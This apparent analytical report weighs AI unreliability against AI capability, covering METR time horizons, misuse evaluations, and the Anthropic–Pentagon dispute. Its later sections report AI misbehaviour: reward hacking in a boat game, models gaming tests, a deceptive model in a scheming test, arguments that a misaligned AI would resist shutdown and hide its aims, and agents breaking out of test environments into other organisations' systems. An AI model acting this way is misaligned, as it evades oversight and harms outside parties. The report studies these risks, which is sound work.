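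Random mistakes are also easier to remove than consistent ones. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right about 84% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts did reduce incoherence. The method suits questions with short answers, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among five different research plans. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

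False statements of fact may be harder to remove. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual training objectives would lead a model to produce errors even if everything in its training data were true. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right one. No general rule predicts a dissertation's title, so a model that has not retained it can only make up a plausible one or admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models that reason at length or look things up.

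Ordinary test scoring discourages models from admitting that they don't know. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing improves the expected score even at odds of a thousand to one against. Taking points off for wrong answers would make "I don't know" the better choice when the model is unsure. Developers control both training and scoring, so this explanation of why models state falsehoods doesn't imply that the rate has to stay high. Rabanser and colleagues measured an improvement in calibration, which suggests that models can learn to signal doubt.

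### Task length at 50% and 80% success

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. This measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

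*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was roughly five times shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

With a constant error rate, the compounding formula predicts that the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The actual gap is wider, partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 is therefore closer to the steady agent than to the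 erratic one, and another attempt would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

Horizons have since grown so long that METR has trouble measuring them. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

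The growth in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive than the early growth.

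If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now around eight hours, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5. Models have, then, quickly become much more reliable on well-specified software tasks of a given length. An 80% success rate is still far below what an airline or a hospital would accept from unsupervised software. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. With a constant error rate, the 99% horizon would be one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or about 35 minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is 40 hours.

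### Work that is hard to check

The strongest recent results come from tasks with definite answers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI.

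People who think unreliability is temporary can point to these results, to the growth in METR's time horizons, and to ordinary work inside OpenAI. According to The Rundown AI, success there rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on the two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Still, the doubling on the shorter tasks in seven months makes it hard to argue that models have stopped becoming more reliable.

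The same figures support the opposite reading, because they are much lower than the benchmark scores. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the company's agents were still failing more than half of the tasks that would take a few hours. Performance also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

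In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap. He used general benchmark scores to estimate the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at the start of September, and got 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and METR's older ratio suggests only eight, but even that would be 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges that critics have argued some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If so, failing at them is little evidence of unreliability.

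The gap could plausibly last because much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some tasks of this harder kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

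*PHYRD* (2026) draws a similar distinction in physics, between 63 problems in which a model must derive published results and 43 in which it must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. It cautions that a matching number doesn't prove the argument behind it is valid, and it attributes the remaining failures to missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as to algebra. Grading only final answers would miss some of those failures.

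On this evidence, unreliability looks temporary wherever a machine or a person can easily check the answer. Models are also improving at work without such a check, but the gains are slower and much harder to measure, and nobody has shown that the gap will close. People also tend to give better models harder tasks, so the failure rate in use may stay high even while the failure rate on any given task falls.

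The unreliability view still holds in a narrower form. The fact that AI makes mistakes is becoming a weaker argument against using a frontier model for a fixed, checkable job, but it remains a strong argument against letting one decide alone where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. On 6 October, OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have ways of finding a wrong sign, but the staff who heard appeals against Idaho's benefit formula had no comparable way to find its mistakes. A more accurate formula would have made fewer mistakes, but those would have been no easier to catch.

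## How AI systems cause harm through what they can do

A model that never made a mistake could still cause harm through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a malicious user gets skilled help from the model. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, if training gives a system the wrong aim and the system is competent enough to act on it.

### The argument from misuse

The argument has four premises. Some people want to cause serious damage. Most of them can't, because they lack the skill, the time or the staff. A model can supply what they lack. And refusals, monitoring and ordinary defences won't stop all of these people.

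According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most about biological attacks, which could do enormous damage and are difficult to defend against. He thinks most lone attackers are disturbed, and that the unskilled ones could gain the most from AI. He thinks attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become widely possible. But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could cause millions of casualties.

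That conclusion depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a large population. Suppose 50 million people could get dangerous help from a model, and each had a one-in-100-million chance of mounting a serious attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack would be about 39% in one year and 92% over five years. If each person's chance were one in 10 billion, the five-year figure would be about 2.5%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which is why informed people can disagree so widely about the danger.

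The weakest premise depends on the kind of attack. Models can clearly supply the programming skill for a cyberattack, so the doubtful premise there is that defenders, who can use the same models, will fail to keep up. In biology, it is less clear that a model can supply what an attacker lacks, because laboratory work takes practice as well as knowledge.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

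A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. Developers usually run one before releasing a model. A full evaluation has five steps.

1. The testers write a threat model, which describes who might do what and what stops them now. One example is a novice who tries to make a dangerous virus without expert help.
2. They choose tasks that stand in for the difficult parts, such as harmless laboratory work or break-ins to computers set up for the purpose.
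3. They measure a baseline. This may be how well experts do on the same tasks, or how far novices get without the model.
4. They set a threshold, the result at which they will treat the model as dangerous. Setting it before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result.
5. They attach a safeguard to the threshold. It could be a filter that blocks dangerous answers, tighter security to stop thieves copying the model, or a decision not to release it.

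At present the company that sells the model often does all of this itself, and it has a motive to find that the model falls below the threshold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei says Anthropic did not ask for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because it was still unclear how best to test for the risks.

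Testing for dangerous capabilities is still difficult. A test exaggerates the danger if its tasks leave out the obstacles that stop real attackers. For example, a model may outscore virologists on a written exam and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

A test can also miss a real danger. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the capability, but when a model fails, the testers may just have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and an attacker with months to spare might do better. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Even an accurate result can go out of date after release, when somebody connects the model to better software. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

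### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Frontier models already do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

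The participants worked without a teacher for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

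| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task. But among people who attended nearly every session, those with AI did significantly better at growing cells (80% versus 63%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

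So few people completed the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a modest benefit likely and a very large one unlikely, but AI may not have helped at all.

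The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. The models gave them usable instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

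The trial could either overstate or understate the risk of terrorism. It gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But participants had only four hours' training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models are also well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

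Developers have since expressed more worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Mythos Preview appeared, Amodei says biological risks "may soon follow" the risks to computer security. He can see what Anthropic's unreleased models do, but this is a forecast by the head of a company, not a measurement of what novices can achieve. The best way to find out would be to repeat the trial with current models and more participants.

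### Cheaper attacks on old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated tools that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences. They combined these with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models.

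The NCSC found that attackers with these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than attackers without them, and could run many attacks cheaply. It said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be harder to detect.

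AI can make familiar attacks more damaging. A small firm with a forgotten password on an old server may have been safe for years because no criminal had time to look for it. Once a model makes the search quick and easy, somebody will look. The model supplies labour here more than expertise, but the third premise of the misuse argument, that a model can supply what attackers lack, still holds.

The NCSC's findings also support an important sceptical argument. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, governments can reduce the harm by getting organisations to take those precautions, whatever happens to frontier models. Restricting new models would do little to stop attackers who already have open ones. The phrase "a marked rise" also gives no figure, and the true size of the increase is uncertain because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

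Three weeks earlier, the same agency had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were finding and fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate, with more than a thousand repairs in a single month to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This fits the November report if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses and had barely started on the newly discovered ones.

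The thousand repairs are also a benefit of the same capability, because attackers can't use a flaw once people have installed the fix. Over time this could favour defenders, but David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more at first because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In December the agency published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is consistent with its November report, which called attackers' use of models familiar, because the step change in the title is in what models can do.

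### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The strongest sign that models can help find something new came on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

Cryptography keeps messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness in the mathematics may affect every program that relies on it, so fixing it may mean replacing the method everywhere rather than repairing a single program. The companies say that these weaknesses have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum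 computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to such methods over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate. Turning a mathematical weakness into a practical attack may take years, but a spy who records encrypted messages today could read them then, and some government secrets will still matter.

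The companies have not named the affected methods or published how they found the weaknesses. This secrecy gives people time to replace the old cryptography, but it also prevents independent cryptographers from judging how serious the problem is. The government's separate warnings make it unlikely that the companies invented the discovery for publicity. Nobody has reported an attack that uses it. The discovery supports part of the misuse argument, because it shows that a model can contribute knowledge attackers didn't have. It doesn't show that attackers will get that knowledge, although the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

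### The argument from loss of control

MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version of the loss-of-control argument. It first claims that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. Its main example is the board game Go, in which programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within about a year. Go is an unusually favourable case for AI because it has exact rules and a definite winner. But models' recent progress in mathematics and programming makes it hard to argue that human ability is a natural limit.

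The next premise is that systems this capable will pursue goals. Companies want AI that can run a long project, which requires choosing intermediate steps, noticing obstacles and finding ways around them. A system that does this well behaves as though it has a goal, whether or not it has anything like a human desire.

Bensinger and colleagues then argue that the aim will very probably be the wrong one, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and the score is only a substitute for what the developers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* gave a simple example in 2016. A program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. It learned to circle in a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more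 than human players.

Anyone watching could see what had gone wrong with the boat. The error is harder to see when people grade a model's answers, because a model can earn a high grade just by seeming helpful. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, as saying that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

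The last premise is that a highly capable system with the wrong aim would be deadly. Yampolskiy and Fox had already argued that such a system would compete with people for resources whatever its goal. It would also have reason to resist being switched off, even without hatred of people or a special wish to survive, because it could achieve almost no aim once it was off. A weak system that resisted would fail and be retrained by its developers, but a strong enough one might hide the problem until they could no longer stop it.

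The argument is weakest where it moves from an imperfect aim to a takeover. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that a system with motives very unlike ours could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, developers have to make sure a system behaves well wherever it could do serious harm, which is a more modest engineering problem than giving it exactly the right values.

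The usual reply is that developers can't rehearse the most important situation. A system that detects a real chance to escape human control is in different circumstances from any it met in training, so its good behaviour up to then may not carry over. This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument difficult to test, because no amount of good behaviour is strong evidence against it.

There is also some evidence against the premise about goals. Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more random the longer they worked, whereas a system steadily pursuing the wrong aim should make consistent ones. But the tests covered ordinary questions and software repairs, and the results don't show what further training on long projects will produce.

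### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

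Christiano's immediate concern is that AI is taking over the work of improving AI. Better models could speed up research, which would produce still better models, and so on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to learn whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. If AI improved this quickly, developers might have very little time to notice that a system's aims had gone wrong.

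In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that without a slowdown there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) will arrive within a year. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If a less capable system couldn't take over, these figures together imply that he thinks a takeover would follow in more than three out of ten cases in which superintelligence arrived that soon.

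Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also thinks security at the leading companies is too weak. If a company paused at a dangerous moment, someone who had stolen its model could continue the work. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect what they have.

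These probabilities are one expert's judgement rather than experimental results. Christiano knows the technology well, and he sits on the board of a company that would lose money from a pause, so he has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. The one-year forecast is most open to doubt, because OpenAI's own agents still often failed at research tasks in October. But their success rate was rising fast, and Christiano's argument is about where that progress leads if AI begins to drive it.

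### The objection that the tests are contrived

Sceptics reply that most of the supposed evidence for loss of control comes from artificial tests. They say that researchers invent a scenario in which misbehaviour is the easiest way to reach a goal, and when the model misbehaves, the press reports that AI is *scheming*, or secretly working towards aims that its developers didn't intend.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to earlier attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1970s, some researchers were convinced that chimpanzees could form sentences in sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that Nim was largely copying signs the teachers had just made. *Lessons from a Chimp* asks scheming researchers to rely less on anecdotes, state their theories more clearly, avoid unjustified talk of what a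 model wants, and use proper control conditions.

A control condition can change how a result should be interpreted. Suppose that in a test, a model deceives its supervisor after reading that the supervisor plans to replace it, which looks like self-preservation. If the model deceives the supervisor just as often when nobody plans to replace it, the threat isn't the cause. The model might be copying a familiar kind of story, or following an instruction to finish its task at any cost. A reader who hears only about the first version of the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

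This is a good objection to claims about motives and about how often models will misbehave in ordinary use. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, and *Lessons from a Chimp* does not dismiss it. A model that deceives people in an artificial test is at least able to deceive them, whatever the reason. Car crash tests are also staged, and their results are useful even though most drivers don't hit walls.

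The objection has also weakened somewhat since 2025, because agents have broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September, though it rejects the word "rogue" as misleading. An agent can cross a boundary without any lasting aim of its own, because that is the quickest way to finish its assigned task. To support the full loss-of-control argument, researchers would need to find the same unintended aim across many tasks, including some where pursuing it lowers the model's score.

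## When a system is both capable and unreliable

A model may be skilled enough to break into a company's computers and still misunderstand an instruction to stay out of them. Such a model can do more damage than a weaker one that makes the same mistake.

### How harm can grow while errors become rarer

A simple formula separates the quantities involved:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

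Suppose people use a model 1 million times a year and it fails 1% of the time, or 10,000 times. Its successor fails only 0.1% of the time, so people trust it with more work and use it 100 million times a year. Each use is a tenth as likely to fail, but the number of failures rises to 100,000. The total falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows.

As systems improve, each failure can also do more harm, because people give them more important work and wider access. A chatbot that misreads a request may write a useless paragraph, but an agent that has a company's passwords and makes the same mistake may delete customer records. The example below, including its dollar figures, is invented.

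| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | $10 | $100,000 |
| New model, same kind of work | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | $10 | $1 million |
| New model, riskier work | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |

Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that models have long gamed their tests, but that the consequences become more severe as the models become more powerful.

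The formula leaves out benefits, which may also grow a hundredfold, and the failures of whatever the system replaces, which Waymo's crash record suggests can be worse. An average can also hide the most harmful failure. If 99,999 failures cost $10 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $110, but the $10 million failure accounts for 91% of the harm. A test of a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss it.

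### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a company known for warning about powerful AI, argued that its models were not reliable enough for one of its biggest customers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

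In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two bans. He said frontier models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

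He objected to surveillance mainly because of AI's capability. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The two bans are consistent because errors have different consequences in weapons and surveillance. A weapon that picks the wrong target one time in a hundred is unacceptable, but a surveillance system with the same error rate would still give a government great power over its citizens.

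Amodei's statement includes no error rate for Claude at choosing targets and no comparison with soldiers. His claim is plausible, since agents still give inconsistent results on much easier tasks, but the public cannot check it.

The Pentagon's answer was partly about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never have a veto over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael also made a safety argument, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. A commander would also consider a model unreliable if it refused an order at a critical moment.

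Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on Claude. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Three days earlier he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

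Two courts then disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down one designation. She also blocked the wider bans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

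In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour in training. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter under that law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for sabotage and deceit, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

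On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. The second designation was still in force in November. The rulings concern procurement law, free speech and fair procedure, so they don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

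### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and an American missile hit a primary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead, many of them children, range from at least 150, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, to at least 175.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system helped officers identify priority targets and choose which weapons to use against them. Maven reportedly included Claude, which the Pentagon was still using during the phase-out.

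The best-supported explanation for the strike is that officers drew up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reports this as a preliminary finding. The school had been there for several years and had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

Nobody has established what part AI played, if any. Military investigators were looking into it, though officials told the *Times* that the strike would be "human error" whatever the investigators found. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings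 by 26 November.

Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic may be unable to find out what Claude did because, according to the court order, the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude.

The strike therefore doesn't show that an AI system picked out a school, but since by all accounts people chose to attack, it does show that banning fully autonomous weapons leaves a large risk untouched. Dataconomy reports that Maven helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers were presumably working at once.

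Suppose that 1% of targets rest on an outdated record. A staff that prepares 100 targets a day will make an average of one such mistake a day. If software lets the same staff prepare 1,000 a day, the average will rise to ten, even if the software adds no errors of its own. To keep the number of wrong strikes the same, officers would have to catch a much larger share of the mistakes, with less time to check each target.

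### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, during a test of hacking skills, had got out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had weakened or removed the models' usual safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do this.

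People who worry about unreliability can point out that the agents went beyond their assignment and that basic precautions failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's three incidents to a misconfigured outside test environment. People who worry about capability can reply that a weaker model, given the same opening, would not have broken into anyone's systems. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented" and said it involved state-of-the-art hacking ability.

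These explanations are compatible. When two outside testers later reported more incidents, OpenAI attributed them to a combination of the testing set-up and the models' growing capabilities. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one for every 47,000 runs. That error rate would be excellent for a program that sorts email, but it is poor for one that can break into a stranger's computers.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longstanding critic of language models, has both concerns. In *LLMs* (Marcus, June 2025), he called the models dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous. After the Hugging Face incident, he told PBS that AI systems were becoming more powerful but were "fundamentally not actually that smart" (Brangham and Norris). He argued that a company can't simply tell an agent not to steal passwords and expect it to understand. On this view, a powerful agent is dangerous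 partly because its understanding is poor.

Marcus himself cited a detail that complicates this explanation. During the break-in, a model's output described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". That suggests the model could recognise the limit and crossed it anyway, which is closer to a failure of alignment than of understanding. It also means a competent monitoring system could have raised the alarm. Marcus wants binding standards for containing and monitoring agents, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

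### Where the remedies conflict

Misuse needs a formula of its own, because a model that helps a criminal has done what its user asked:

expected harm from misuse = malicious attempts × success rate × average harm per success

Making a model more reliable reduces failures for honest users, but it can also help malicious users succeed more often. If 1,000 people try to commit a crime with a model's help and their success rate rises from 1% to 50%, the number of successful crimes rises from 10 to 500. Better safeguards could prevent some of that increase.

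Limits on release can keep a powerful new model away from criminals, but they don't help a hospital that bought a poor sepsis alarm years ago. They also wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, since one of the models involved was unreleased.

| Remedy | Faulty hospital alarm | Criminal with a capable model | Agent that leaves its test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a more capable model | Usually helps | Makes things worse without better safeguards | Could help or harm |
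| Delay or limit release | No effect | Helps until similar models are available elsewhere | No effect during testing |
| Test the product at each hospital | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Monitor use and intervene | Helps | Helps, unless the criminal runs the model privately | Helps |

Safeguards against misuse can make a model fail its honest users. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous diseases may well block people who work to prevent those diseases. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic had to work with the agency and other companies to fix this.

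Hugging Face had a similar problem while it was under attack. Platformer reports that the company could not use the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Giving trusted organisations wider access would help, but somebody has to decide in advance which organisations to trust.

### "Normal technology" and the case for resilience

Some researchers would put more of the effort into the places where people use AI. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts tend to treat AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own.

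Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, and they want better evidence on whether AI could speed up its own improvement. But they expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do. A hospital, for instance, must retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better model makes much difference to patients.

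Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures and attacks, and that it must become central. A hospital that can run on paper for a week has some protection against both a faulty update and a cyberattack, so it doesn't need to know which is more likely. The British finding that standard security practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks also supports this approach.

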